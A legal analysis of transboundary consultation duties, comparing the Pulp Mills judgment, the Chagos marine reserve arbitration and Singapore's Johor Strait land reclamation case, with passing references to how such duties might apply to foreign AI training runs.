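| 14 February 2005 | Initial authorisation of the Botnia mill and an adjacent port | Uruguay has sent CARU no documents on Botnia, despite a request in November 2004 |
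| 12 April 2005 | Clearance and groundworks at the Botnia site | Uruguay does not inform CARU in advance |
| 31 May 2005 | | The foreign ministers create a joint group to settle the dispute within 180 days |
| 5 July 2005 | Construction of the Botnia port | Uruguay informs CARU on 15 August |
| 22 August 2005 | Chimney and concrete foundations for the Botnia mill | Uruguay hands over the Botnia file between August 2005 and January 2006 |
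| 28 November 2005 | Ground clearing at the ENCE site | Talks continue |
| 18 January 2006 | Construction of the Botnia mill itself | Talks continue |
| 31 January and 3 February 2006 | | Uruguay, then Argentina, declares that the talks have failed |

Argentina received the ENCE assessment 18 days after Uruguay had authorised the mill, and waited about six months for the Botnia file. The first authorisation caused particular anger because Uruguay issued it on the day the two presidents met. According to Argentina, the Uruguayan president promised at that meeting to authorise nothing until he had dealt with Argentina's environmental concerns. Uruguay denied this. CARU then suspended its work for more than six months because the governments could not agree on how to carry out the consultation.

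Argentina sued in May 2006. That September, ENCE announced it would not build at the site, a decision Payne attributes to public pressure. Botnia's mill started production in November 2007, more than two years before the judgment.

### Informing the commission and notifying Argentina

Uruguay argued that it could not usefully inform CARU early on, because it would not yet have enough data for anyone to judge the risk. It said a government could even grant the initial authorisation before informing CARU. The judges disagreed, because CARU's first task is only to decide whether a plan needs the full procedure, and it does not need a finished impact assessment for that. A state must inform CARU once the plan is developed enough for this quick review, and at the latest after a company has applied for the initial authorisation but before officials grant it. Uruguay had missed this deadline for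 both mills.

Uruguay also replied that CARU already knew about the projects. ENCE's representatives had spoken to it in July 2002 and Botnia's in April 2004, well before each authorisation. The International Court of Justice held that information from companies or other private sources cannot replace the state's own notice. It cited an earlier case in which France owed Djibouti reasons for refusing legal assistance and could not rely on press reports to supply them. The rule also has a practical justification, since a government takes responsibility for the account it gives, while a company may describe its project selectively and has no duty under the treaty to answer the neighbour's questions.

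Uruguay should then have notified Argentina, which required more than the earlier step. The judges said that notification lets the neighbour help ensure that the impact assessment is complete, so the state of origin must send the assessment before it decides whether the project is environmentally acceptable. Argentina could have pointed to a missing pollutant or a better site while Uruguay's officials were still studying the ENCE file. By 27 October 2003 it could only ask them to reopen a decision. Uruguay said that its regulations had allowed it to authorise first, but a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty.

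The neighbour's part in the assessment is limited. The Court left the content of an assessment to each state, which must take account of the project's size and likely effects. It also found that the documents Argentina relied on created no legal duty to consult the people living along the river. Payne finds this somewhat surprising, given how much modern environmental treaties emphasise public consultation. The Court did accept that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks.

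Uruguay's last defence was that Argentina had agreed to replace the treaty procedure with direct talks. In March 2004 the foreign ministers had reached an understanding that Uruguay would provide information on the construction of the ENCE mill and CARU would monitor the water once the mill was running. The Court accepted that two states may set aside their usual procedure for a particular project, but Uruguay could not rely on the understanding because it had never sent CARU the promised information. The 2005 agreement to create a negotiating group did not help Uruguay either, because the Court read its reference to plants "that are being constructed" as a statement of fact and not as Argentina's acceptance of the mills.

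### No building during the talks

Article 9 of the treaty allows a state to carry out its project if the neighbour raises no objection or fails to reply within 180 days. It does not expressly forbid the state to start earlier, but the judges inferred that prohibition from the article and from the treaty's purpose of managing the river jointly. The state may therefore neither authorise nor build the project during the procedure, including the talks. Argentina called this the "no construction obligation".

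The judges reasoned that there would be "no point" in the treaty's cooperation mechanism if the state of origin did not wait for the result. In the negotiations, Argentina might want a different site, cleaner equipment or stricter limits on discharges, and Uruguay could offer these most easily before it had committed itself. Each new permit and each completed structure would make a change more expensive. A government that kept building would therefore strengthen its bargaining position the longer the talks continued.

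Uruguay acknowledged that international law requires a state to hold off on a project during negotiations, but it argued that the rule did not cover preliminary work such as the foundations of the Botnia mill. The Court rejected this exception, holding that such work was "an integral part" of building the mills and noting that Uruguay alone had approved the sites.

Greenwood agreed that Uruguay had informed and notified too late, but disagreed that it had broken the standstill. In his view, the treaty aims to prevent damage to the river during the talks, and clearing vegetation or laying foundations is unlikely to cause any. A government can negotiate sincerely while preparing in case the talks end in its favour, though it risks wasting its money if they do not. He would have found bad faith only if the negotiating record as a whole showed that Uruguay did not intend to hold meaningful talks.

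He also counted the 180 days differently. If they began when the ministers created the negotiating group on 31 May 2005, they had run out before Uruguay authorised construction of the mill itself on 18 January 2006. Argentina had in any case declared in a diplomatic note on 14 December 2005 that the talks had produced no agreement. The majority treated the period as ending on 3 February 2006, when Argentina joined Uruguay in declaring that the talks had failed, so by its count the January permit came about two weeks too early.

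Greenwood's test protects the river, while the majority's protects the negotiation as well. The majority has the better argument about the foundations, because Argentina objected to the location of the mills and concrete foundations largely settle where a mill will stand. The majority's position is weaker on clearing vegetation, which costs little and leaves the choice of site open. But its rule is easier to apply, since judges can compare the dates of permits with the dates of meetings and need not decide whether a government was sincere. The line between preparing and building matters for any project that starts gradually, including a training run.

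### What makes negotiations meaningful

During the standstill, both governments must negotiate properly. The judges took their standard from *North Sea Continental Shelf*, a 1969 judgment on how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the seabed. States that have a duty to negotiate must behave so that the negotiations are "meaningful". The Pulp Mills judgment quotes only that part of the test. The commentary on the 2001 Articles on Prevention, in the version the United Nations circulated that June, includes the rest: negotiations are not meaningful when either side "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". The International Law Commission added that it believed the same standard of good faith applied to consultations.

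The test also applies to the affected state. A government that demands the cancellation of a project and refuses to discuss any smaller change is not negotiating meaningfully, and Spain came close to this in March 1956 when it declined to discuss quantities of water. The affected state may still oppose the project when the talks end, because a duty to negotiate has never included a duty to agree. The Court cited a 1931 advisory opinion on a railway between Lithuania and Poland for that point. A state of origin may likewise keep its plan, but it must have been willing to consider changing it.

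In Pulp Mills, Uruguay's authorisation of construction before the talks ended was enough to establish a breach, so the judges did not need to examine whether either side had been willing to change its position. The joint group met twelve times between August 2005 and January 2006, but the judges did not compare the proposals each government made there, whereas the Lac Lanoux arbitrators had compared France's successive offers. The judgment left undecided a harder case, in which a government stops all work for 180 days, attends every meeting and answers each question politely, but never considers a change. That government would have respected the standstill but still failed to negotiate under the 1969 test. Proving this would require evidence of what its officials were prepared to consider, which the neighbour will rarely have.

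### Proceeding at its own risk

The judges then asked what Uruguay had to do after the talks failed. Argentina argued that construction should remain suspended until the Court had decided the dispute. It denied that this would be a veto, because the Court, not Argentina, would make the final decision. Uruguay replied that such a rule would let one country block a project essential to the other's development.

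The majority sided with Uruguay, finding that the treaty did not extend the standstill beyond the negotiation period, either expressly or by implication. The judges also refused to act as a licensing authority, because the treaty gave them jurisdiction over disputes about its interpretation and application but no power to decide "in the last resort" whether a project should go ahead. They could rule on whether a mill broke the treaty's pollution rules, but not grant or refuse a permit by weighing its jobs and exports against the worries of people across the river. The state of origin could therefore build "at its own risk" once the negotiation period was over.

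The phrase means that the state may act before a court has ruled, but remains responsible if its project turns out to be unlawful. Greenwood explains that the neighbour may go to court, and the judges may find that the works violate the treaty's substantive rules, such as those on pollution. They could order the state to restore the earlier situation or pay damages. Permission to proceed is not a finding that the project is lawful, and it does not excuse earlier failures to inform, notify or wait.

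The state of origin must still consider its neighbour's interests after the talks end. Uruguay itself relied on Article 9(3) of the 2001 Articles, which preserves the affected state's rights but lets the state of origin proceed after failed consultations if it still takes the affected state's interests into account. The commentary calls the duty to consider those interests a "measure of self-regulation" and notes that the state of origin can perform it better after the talks, because it then knows its neighbour's concerns.

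Self-regulation is a modest protection, since the state of origin decides how much weight those interests deserve. The protection of rights is stronger and, according to the commentary, covers rights under any rule of international or domestic law, along with the right to ask for an independent fact-finding commission. Another draft in the United Nations records of the Commission's work also used the words "at its own risk" for a state that pursued a hazardous activity. Article 9(3) does not contain those words, but it has much the same effect because it preserves the affected state's rights.

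### Two judges who would have made Uruguay wait

Not all the judges accepted that Uruguay could build while the case was pending. Skotnikov (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Skotnikov*, argued that once talks had failed, Uruguay could lawfully only abandon the project or itself bring the dispute to the Court. Article 12 of the treaty provides that if the parties do not agree within 180 days, the procedure for judicial settlement "shall be followed". He wrote that this article would be pointless if it only reminded the governments that they could go to court, because Article 60 already allowed them to. He also argued that letting a state build something unlawful and then tear it down was not the "optimum and rational" use of the river that the treaty calls for.

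Skotnikov also rejected the worry that the Court would be issuing permits. If Uruguay brought the case, he argued, the Court would be deciding whether Argentina's objection violated Uruguay's right to make proper use of the river. He also quoted the head of Uruguay's delegation to CARU. In December 2005, a senator had asked her what would have happened if Uruguay had consulted Argentina and Argentina had said no. She replied that Uruguay would not have carried out the works and would have had to go to an international tribunal.

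Vinuesa (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*. Vinuesa, whom Argentina had appointed to the bench for the case, read Articles 9 and 12 together to mean that a state may build if its neighbour does not object or if the two reach an agreement, and otherwise must wait for the judgment. He accused the majority of appearing to reward governments that negotiate in bad faith, since Uruguay had broken the rules during the talks and then gained the right to carry on when the talks failed. He also took the narrower position that, even if a state may build on its own land at its own risk, it should not start operating the plant, and so using the shared river, before the Court has ruled.

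The two judges have a good argument from the text. "Shall be followed" sounds compulsory, and the majority's reading leaves Article 12 with little effect. The article might still mark the point at which negotiations have lasted long enough for either side to sue, because Article 60 covers only disputes that direct negotiations cannot settle, but that is a small role for a provision worded so firmly.

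The practical arguments are more evenly balanced. The case took almost four years, and Uruguay had warned that even a suspension might cause the companies to give up. Under Skotnikov's rule, a neighbour with a weak case could have delayed the mills for that long by maintaining its objection. That would be a temporary veto, which is enough to end some projects. But the majority let Uruguay reach the end of the procedure without completing its earlier stages. Uruguay had never properly informed CARU or notified Argentina, yet the judges treated the talks of 2005 and 2006 as the treaty's negotiation period and allowed that period to expire. Vinuesa's complaint about bad faith is strong on this point. The majority could have met it without requiring Uruguay to wait for a judgment, by holding that the negotiation period does not start until the state of origin has given proper notice.

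His distinction between construction and operation is also attractive because it would have let Botnia build while protecting the river from discharges until the judges had examined the evidence. But it would have left a finished factory idle from November 2007 to April 2010. The majority did not discuss this compromise.

### What comes from the treaty and what from general law

CARU, its 30-day review and the two 180-day periods exist only because Argentina and Uruguay agreed to them. The Court also derived the standstill, and the freedom to build once it ended, from articles of the 1975 treaty that other states cannot invoke. The treaty also gave the Court jurisdiction over the dispute. Without a court or tribunal to hear the neighbour's claim, a government that proceeds at its own risk may risk little.

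Some of the judgment applies more widely. The Court held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may have a significant adverse effect across a border, especially on a shared resource. The state must carry out the assessment before the project begins and, where necessary, monitor the project's effects throughout its life. The duties to prevent harm with due diligence and to negotiate in good faith also apply generally.

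It is harder to tell whether the standstill comes from the treaty alone or also from general international law. The judges called the treaty "perfectly in keeping" with international law on the subject, and their argument that talks become pointless if the builder does not wait would apply to any duty to negotiate. Uruguay had also conceded that a general duty to hold back existed. But one party's concession does not establish a rule for everyone, and the Court never held that general law imposes a standstill. The 2001 Articles expressly impose one for up to six months, while the state of origin waits for its neighbour's reply to the notification, but Article 9 contains no similar ban for the consultations that follow. The Lac Lanoux award also weighs against a general standstill.

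An affected state without a treaty like that of 1975 would therefore have to argue for a pause from good faith. That argument is strong in principle, but it does not settle how long the pause should last. The treaty set a limit of 180 days, whereas the 2001 Articles only require the states to agree on a reasonable timetable when consultations begin. If they cannot agree on one, a state of origin in a hurry may declare that the talks have failed while its neighbour insists that they have barely started. The state of origin's freedom to proceed after consultations has firmer support outside the treaty than its duty to pause during them, because Article 9(3) provides for that freedom directly.

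### The remedy and the monitoring of the mill

The Court declared, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and it held that this declaration was a sufficient remedy.

Argentina had asked for much more, including the dismantling of the mill, and had some reason to think this possible. When it sued in May 2006, it also asked the judges to suspend construction until they decided the case. Uruguay replied that construction would not create an accomplished fact, because it accepted the risk of having to dismantle the mills if it lost. The International Court of Justice (2006) refused the suspension that July, partly because it was not convinced that a breach of the procedure would be impossible to remedy later. It added that Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks" of an adverse ruling, and that a court could still order the works stopped, modified or dismantled.

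In 2010 the judges reasoned that ordering the mill's demolition for a breach of procedure alone would not be appropriate, because Uruguay had been free to build after 3 February 2006 and the mill had not broken the treaty's rules on pollution. Argentina had warned in 2006 that without a suspension its right to the procedure would become "purely theoretical". The outcome largely bears this out, since a right to consultation before construction is worth little if the only remedy is a declaration after the factory has opened. Payne doubts whether it is realistic to expect a state to dismantle a major project once it has been built.

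Uruguay could still have lost the mill if Argentina had proved serious pollution, but Argentina bore the burden of proof. The judges accepted that a precautionary approach might help them interpret the treaty, but held that it did not require Uruguay to prove the mill safe. Argentina's evidence included a fish with elevated levels of dioxins. Uruguay answered that the species migrates widely and that many other factories operate along the river. The judges found no clear link between the dioxins and the mill, and they held by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached the treaty's environmental obligations.

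Argentine campaigners had more effect through the project's lenders. A campaign by an Argentine environmental group led one lender to withdraw. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, decided to support the Botnia mill despite Argentina's objections, but it commissioned a consultancy, EcoMetrix, to study the mill's likely environmental effects and then monitor the plant. Payne credits the campaigners and the Corporation's environmental policies with improving the mill's pollution controls and monitoring. The day before the judgment, the Corporation published a report by EcoMetrix which found that the mill was meeting the standards predicted for it.

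In November 2004 CARU had approved its own plan to monitor water quality near the mills, and at the 2006 hearings Uruguay offered continuous joint monitoring with Argentina. In April 2010 the Court held that cooperation under the treaty includes ongoing monitoring of a plant such as Botnia's. Uruguay had to keep checking the mill and enforcing the rules on its operator, and both governments had to let CARU monitor the river and assess the mill's effects on it. Two days after the judgment, Payne reported that both governments had promised to strengthen their work through CARU. Protesters who had been blocking bridges between the two countries said they would continue, partly because of smells and noise that the treaty did not cover.

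## The Chagos marine reserve and consultation that fell short

Pulp Mills left open how judges should treat a government that attends every meeting but never seriously considers changing its plan. Five arbitrators came close to answering that question in 2015, when they examined how Britain had consulted Mauritius about a huge marine reserve around the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Britain had also consulted the United States about the reserve, so the arbitrators could compare how it had treated the two governments.

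### The reserve and the promises of 1965

Britain once governed the Chagos islands as part of its colony of Mauritius. In November 1965 it split them off as the British Indian Ocean Territory so that the United States could have a military base there. The base occupies Diego Garcia, the largest island. Mauritius became independent in 1968 and claims the whole archipelago.

Mauritian ministers had agreed to the split at Lancaster House in September 1965, in return for several promises. Britain would give the islands back once it no longer needed them for defence, let Mauritius have the benefit of any oil or minerals discovered there, and use its influence with the United States to keep fishing rights in the archipelago available to Mauritius "as far as practicable". Mauritian boats kept fishing there under British administration, and could do so until 2010, according to Mauritius' *Notification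 under Article 287 and Annex VII, Article 1 of UNCLOS* (2010), which opened the case.

On 1 April 2010 the British Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, announced a reserve covering the 200-mile zone that Britain claimed around the islands, about 640,000 square kilometres of sea. Commercial fishing ended when the last licences expired that autumn, though people at the American base could still fish for recreation. Mauritius began its case that December under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one member take another to arbitration over many maritime disputes. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's press release, *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* (2015), records that the tribunal gave its award on 18 March 2015.

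### What passed between the two governments

Mauritius learned of the proposed reserve from a British newspaper in February 2009. It protested in March, and Britain replied that the proposal came from conservation groups. The two governments discussed the reserve that July in Port Louis, the Mauritian capital, during talks that also covered sovereignty and fishing. Mauritius welcomed environmental protection in principle, and Britain later relied on this as a sign of support. But the plan was still at an early stage, and welcoming conservation in general does not mean agreeing to a complete fishing ban.

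In November 2009 Britain opened a public consultation on three options: banning fishing throughout the zone, making exceptions for some fishing in open water, or protecting only the vulnerable reefs. Mauritius objected that the two governments should have settled the matter between themselves first. British officials invited it to respond to the public consultation, which drew about a quarter of a million responses, most of them signatures on petitions. The invitation put a state with legal claims to the fish and the islands on much the same footing as a member of the public.

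Later that month the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, raised the matter with Gordon Brown, his British counterpart, at a Commonwealth summit in Trinidad. Ramgoolam came away believing that Brown had promised to put the project on hold. Britain did not accept that he had, and it continued the consultation without clearing up the misunderstanding. Mauritius then refused to hold another round of talks while the public consultation continued.

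In late March 2010 Britain was still telling Mauritius that it had made no decision. Some Foreign Office officials wanted more time. With a general election weeks away, one warned colleagues that an immediate announcement would look like policy made to suit a political timetable. Miliband telephoned Ramgoolam on 1 April to tell him of the decision and announced it the same day.

### From "due regard" to a duty to consult

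The convention does not expressly require a state to consult its neighbours before creating a marine reserve, so the arbitrators derived the duty from three more general provisions. Article 56(2) requires a coastal state to have "due regard" to the rights of other states when it acts in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Article 2(3) makes a state's sovereignty over its territorial sea, the belt nearest the coast, subject to other rules of international law, which the arbitrators took to include a duty to act in good faith. Article 194(4) bars a state from unjustifiably interfering with other states' lawful activities when it takes measures against marine pollution.

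Mauritius first had to show that it held rights that deserved this regard. Britain argued that the promises of 1965 were political and created no legal obligations. A bargain between Britain and its own colony might have had no force in international law, but Britain had repeated the promises after independence, and Mauritius had relied on them. The arbitrators held that the principle of estoppel therefore prevented Britain from denying that the promises were binding. On fishing, they dealt only with the territorial sea, because compulsory arbitration under the convention does not cover most disputes over a coastal state's control of fish in its wider zone.

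The arbitrators then had to decide how much regard Britain owed to Mauritius's rights. They did not forbid Britain from ever impairing those rights, but they also did not let it merely note them and proceed as it wished. The regard due depended on the nature and importance of the rights, how badly the reserve would impair them, how important the reserve was, and whether Britain had other ways to achieve its purpose. A government cannot weigh these things reliably by itself. British officials could read the 1965 record in their archives, but they could not learn from it how much the fishing still mattered to Mauritius or which compromise it would accept. The arbitrators therefore reasoned that due regard will usually involve at least some consultation with the state that holds the rights. In this case, they held that due regard and good faith required Britain to consult Mauritius and to balance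 Mauritius's rights against its own.

Britain's promise to return the islands made its duty broader than the fishing dispute alone would suggest. Mauritius had an interest in the archipelago's condition when it was returned, as well as in the return itself. Mauritius could in theory abolish the reserve after taking over, but reopening one of the world's largest protected areas to fishing fleets would provoke strong opposition. By creating the reserve, Britain was therefore narrowing a choice that it had promised to hand to Mauritius eventually.

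### A duty without a physical risk

Britain had to consult about the Chagos reserve because the reserve would restrict rights that another state already held. This duty applied whether or not the reserve was good for the sea. The reserve's stated purpose was to protect the environment, and it threatened no physical harm of the kind that the 2001 Articles on Prevention cover.

This kind of duty avoids some of the difficulties that Costa Rica faced over the dredging of the San Juan. Mauritius did not have to prove that an accident was likely, or wait for a British impact assessment to confirm a risk, because the ban was certain to affect its fishing. But it did have to identify a particular right, which it could do only because Britain had made promises 45 years earlier. A state that fears a foreign project usually has no such promise to cite. A government worried about a training run abroad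 would have to find a treaty or promise that the run would affect, or rely on the duty to prevent harm.

The award also blurs the distinction that the Lac Lanoux arbitrators drew between rights, which France had to respect, and interests, which it had only to consider. Mauritius held rights, but the due regard test allowed Britain to limit them if it had weighed them properly and had good enough reasons. This is partly because the wording of the fishing promise had always limited it to what was practicable. Even so, a right under the convention can protect the affected state less than one would expect, so the quality of the consultation matters more.

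### How Britain treated the United States

The United States also had rights in the territory under a 1966 agreement with Britain about its use for defence. The arbitrators found that Britain had told the Americans about the plan in good time and given them information. Britain had also shown that it understood their concerns, had suggested compromises and had been willing to offer assurances. Foreign Office officials had worked out how to reconcile the reserve with American interests. The arbitrators remarked that all of this was noticeably absent from Britain's dealings with Mauritius.

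According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from May 2009, a senior British official assured American diplomats that the reserve would not interfere with military use of the territory, and said the two governments would need to negotiate the details carefully to protect American interests. This was six months before the public consultation opened, when Britain could still design the reserve around the base.

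Mauritius asked for direct talks about its fishing rights and for the public consultation to be paused during them. Britain gave a general assurance that the reserve would not affect its promise to return the islands, but this did not protect Mauritius's fishing in the meantime. Britain did not work through the three options with Mauritius to see whether any of them could preserve some of that fishing. It had adapted the plan to American concerns before the public saw it, but treated Mauritius's concerns as objections to a plan already in progress.

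The arbitrators used the American talks as evidence of what Britain could do when it took another government's rights seriously. They did not create a rule that a state must consult every government equally. The Americans ran a large military base in the territory, so Britain could reasonably spend more time on their concerns than on a small fishery. Affected states rarely have this kind of evidence about talks with other governments. In this case, internal British papers had become available through litigation. The comparison would also be impossible if a government had consulted nobody properly. But it would suit a dispute in which a state of origin had briefed its allies about an AI project and told its rivals nothing.

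### What was wrong with the consultation

Britain's most basic mistake was to assume that Mauritius had no fishing rights in the territorial sea. Officials who believed this could not weigh those rights, however many meetings they held. They also decided that the reserve was in Mauritius's interest without checking with the Mauritian government, even though the Lac Lanoux arbitrators had already held that an affected state is the judge of its own interests. The conclusion itself was plausible, because a state that expects to recover some islands might well want healthy reefs around them.

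The arbitrators also criticised the exchanges for containing too little information and reasoning on the points in dispute. They accepted that environmental concerns might justify restricting Mauritian fishing under Article 194(4), but only if Britain had engaged seriously with Mauritius to explain why the ban was necessary and to explore less restrictive measures. By this standard, a government has to give reasons that the other side can test, and give them while an alternative is still possible.

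Britain's handling of the Trinidad meeting made matters worse. Britain knew what Mauritius thought Brown had said there, whatever his actual words, and could have corrected the misunderstanding with a short letter. It did not, so Mauritius based its diplomacy on a pause that was not happening. Mauritius was also partly responsible for the breakdown because it refused further talks. But it was asking Britain to suspend a parallel process and had not ruled out a reserve, so its position was more flexible than Spain's in March 1956.

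The arbitrators also found no good reason for the haste at the end. No environmental emergency required an announcement on 1 April, and another few months of talks would have done the reefs little harm. Miliband may not have decided until that week, so Britain may have been telling the truth when it said in March that it had made no decision. But this hardly mattered to Mauritius, because a formally open decision can already be settled in practice if nobody with the power to change it is listening to the state it affects. By the time of the telephone call, Ramgoolam could only protest.

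Most of these faults resemble items on the Lac Lanoux list of bad-faith conduct, but the arbitrators did not need to find that Britain had acted dishonestly. Mauritius alleged that Britain's real aim was to stop the islanders it had removed around 1970 from returning, and the tribunal left that allegation undecided. The award is more useful to other affected states as a result, because they can prove that a consultation was inadequate without proving a hidden motive.

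### A breach, but no veto

The tribunal declared unanimously that Britain had breached Articles 2(3), 56(2) and 194(4). *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration*, an article in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, describes these as breaches of duties to consult Mauritius and give due regard to its rights. The arbitrators stressed that they objected to how Britain had created the reserve and took no view on the reserve's merits. They invited the two governments to hold the negotiations that should have come first. The award does not rule out that Britain could lawfully have created the same reserve over Mauritius's objections if it had consulted properly, considered the alternatives and explained why only a complete ban would do.

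Mauritius had sought something closer to a veto. It asked the tribunal to rule that Britain was not the "coastal state" entitled to create such a reserve or, failing that, that Britain could not create one unilaterally because Mauritius had some of a coastal state's rights. Three of the five arbitrators held that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over these claims because the real dispute was about sovereignty, so it never decided whether Mauritius could forbid the reserve.

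The other two, James Kateka and Rüdiger Wolfrum, would have taken up the sovereignty question. They agreed that Britain had breached the convention, but wrote in their partial dissent that Britain had put British and American defence interests above the rights of Mauritius in 1965, and had shown a similar disregard for those rights in the fishing ban of 2010. Their account explains the unequal treatment better than carelessness does, because Britain had little difficulty consulting when it needed the other government's cooperation. It also suggests that a duty to consult can achieve only so much between unequal states. Better meetings might have saved some Mauritian fishing, but they would not have answered the complaint that Britain had no right to be in the Chagos Islands.

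The fishing ban stayed in force after the award, although Britain could have suspended it far more easily than Uruguay could have dismantled a mill. Mauritius made more progress on sovereignty. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible, and in May 2025 the two governments signed a treaty to transfer them, with Britain keeping extensive rights over Diego Garcia for 99 years. Mauritius committed to protecting the sea around the islands with its own reserve. Britain agreed to help establish and manage any such reserve, according to a Foreign Office answer in the UK Parliament's *Mauritius* (2026).

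That treaty has not taken effect. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) reports that Britain failed to pass the necessary legislation after the United States withdrew its support, and that the British defence secretary conceded in September 2026 that the deal could not go ahead without American backing. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that Ramgoolam and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed in November to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year.

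## The Johor Strait land reclamation and a project changed by joint experts

Singapore redesigned part of a large land reclamation project to meet Malaysia's concerns, although Malaysia never obtained a ruling that Singapore had broken the law. Mauritius, by contrast, won its case, but the British fishing ban stayed in force. Malaysia had no veto over the works and told the judges it did not claim one. Its influence came from a treaty that let it start a case without Singapore's agreement, and from a court order that sent the disputed facts to experts appointed by both governments.

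### The works and the alleged harm

The Straits of Johor separate Singapore from the Malaysian mainland. In 2003, Singapore had about four million people on 680 square kilometres and had been reclaiming land from the sea for more than a century. In its written response to Malaysia's case, Singapore (2003) described two projects that would together enlarge the country by nearly eight per cent. It was adding 3,310 hectares around the islands of Pulau Tekong and Pulau Ubin, in the east, under contracts worth S$1.758 billion so far. The Tuas View Extension, in the west, would add 1,908 hectares for about S$4 billion. Work had begun at both sites in 2000.

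Malaysia first protested in January 2002, claiming that part of the Tuas works lay in its own waters. That April it added environmental complaints, saying that the reclamation was eroding some places and silting up others, obstructing floodwater, and reducing coastal fishermen's catch. It also objected that the enlarged Tekong would narrow Kuala Johor, a waterway used by ships, and it later warned of danger to jetties. In its request to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), Malaysia said that measures against damage such as coastal erosion could be very expensive.

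### Which side should produce the evidence

Malaysia asked for a meeting of senior officials three times between April and July 2002, and Singapore refused each time. Singapore replied that a meeting would be useful only if Malaysia supplied specific new facts or arguments, and Malaysia's lawyers later read out these replies at the hearing recorded in ITLOS's *Verbatim Record* (2003). In *MFA Spokesman's Comments* (2003), Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) complained that Malaysia had promised technical reports and then sent nothing for more than a year. Michael Reisman, one of Singapore's lawyers, asked the judges to imagine officials receiving Malaysia's note of April 2002 and wanting to know where the erosion was and when it had happened.

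Malaysia replied that Singapore held the information needed to answer such questions. Malaysian researchers had written their studies without access to the project's documents, staff or local data, and Singapore had warned them off when they approached the site. Singapore's published plans had not given much warning either. According to James Crawford, who argued for Malaysia, the 1991 plan showed only a modest extension of Tekong by 2000 and put off the larger one until an unspecified "Year X". In 1999 Singapore approved a final outline that almost doubled the island's size.

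Crawford argued that Singapore had never carried out a proper environmental impact assessment of either project. He found only two references to Malaysia in Singapore's summary report on Tekong, both explaining where Singapore was. Singapore answered that it had commissioned studies, including a hydraulic model, and that several agencies had reviewed the plans. It argued that because these studies showed no foreseeable risk of serious harm, the law of the sea convention did not require it to notify or consult Malaysia.

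Costa Rica later faced the same difficulty over the dredging of the San Juan. Singapore was entitled to ask for more than a list of fears, and under the 2001 Articles on Prevention, a worried state should also document its concern. But Singapore had years of modelling and monitoring to draw on, none of which Malaysia could inspect before July 2003.

On 4 July 2003 Malaysia began arbitration and sent Singapore its technical reports. Singapore sent its own documents within two weeks and hosted a meeting in August. Singapore attributed the change to the details it had finally received, but Malaysia had sent them as it began arbitration, so it is impossible to say whether the details or the arbitration mattered more.

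The talks then broke down over whether work should continue. No treaty required work to stop during negotiations, as one did in Pulp Mills, so Malaysia had to ask for a pause. Judge Rao's separate opinion, *Land Reclamation in and around the Straits of Johor* (Rao, 2003), quotes Malaysia's note of 22 August, which called it "essential" that Singapore postpone the works, particularly around Tekong. Malaysia also proposed a jointly funded study. Singapore refused to stop, and on 5 September Malaysia went to ITLOS.

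By then Singapore had built structures along almost the entire outer boundary of the eastern project, and most of the remaining work there was filling. Malaysia worried most about Area D, south of Tekong, where a line of steel sheet piles enclosed a stretch of sea. Singapore had not yet built the permanent stone facing along that line, and its lawyers said it would not do so before 2008.

### What the tribunal ordered

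An arbitral tribunal takes time to assemble and longer to decide a case. In the meantime, Article 290 of the convention allows ITLOS to order provisional measures if the situation is urgent. These are temporary but binding instructions that protect each side's rights or prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The judges do not decide at this stage who is right.

Such orders do not always stop a project. Singapore relied on a case in which Finland had asked the International Court of Justice to halt Danish construction across the Great Belt, a strait used by Finnish shipping. The judges let the work continue because Denmark promised not to physically obstruct the channel before the end of 1994, by which time they expected to have ruled. They warned that they might later order Denmark to modify or dismantle what it had built. In another case, the court told France to avoid nuclear tests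 that deposited fallout on Australian territory, but did not prohibit testing as such.

Singapore also argued that Malaysia had to show harm within 19 days, because the arbitral tribunal would be in place by 9 October. Malaysia replied that a tribunal could not protect anyone on the day it was created, and that such a short period would penalise states for continuing to negotiate after filing a claim. Later events supported Malaysia's first point. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor* (2005), the award that ended the case, records that the arbitrators did not adopt their rules of procedure until July 2004.

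ITLOS issued its order on 8 October 2003, one day before Singapore's cut-off, and the judges were unanimous. They ordered the two governments to:

- set up a group of independent experts, on terms that both governments agreed, to determine the effects of the reclamation within a year and propose measures against any harm;
- obtain an interim report on the filling of Area D as soon as possible;
- exchange information regularly and assess the risks of the works;
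- consult promptly on temporary measures for Area D, including suspension or adjustment if necessary.

The judges also directed Singapore not to build in ways that "might cause irreparable prejudice" to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment. Singapore had to take particular account of the experts' reports in complying. The instruction was vague, but a finding by the experts could turn it into a specific limit on the works.

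### Why the works continued

Malaysia had asked for a suspension at both sites. ITLOS did not consider any provisional measures appropriate for the works at Tuas, and at Tekong it left the governments to work out whether a pause was necessary. This was partly because Singapore had already given assurances that it would share information, hear Malaysia's comments and negotiate. On the last day of the hearing, Malaysia itself suggested something less than a suspension. It said that it would accept these assurances if the judges put them on the formal record, and that an undertaking not to fill Area D before the arbitrators ruled would significantly reduce its concerns.

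The evidence was also hard to assess quickly. Malaysia had filed four scientific reports and Singapore two summaries, and the two sides disagreed about whether the works had any appreciable effect. If the judges had ordered a full suspension on that evidence, they would have risked imposing large costs to prevent a harm that might not exist. Singapore said it would have no remedy for those costs if it later won. Sir Elihu Lauterpacht, for Malaysia, fairly objected that Singapore had never produced figures for the cost of stopping.

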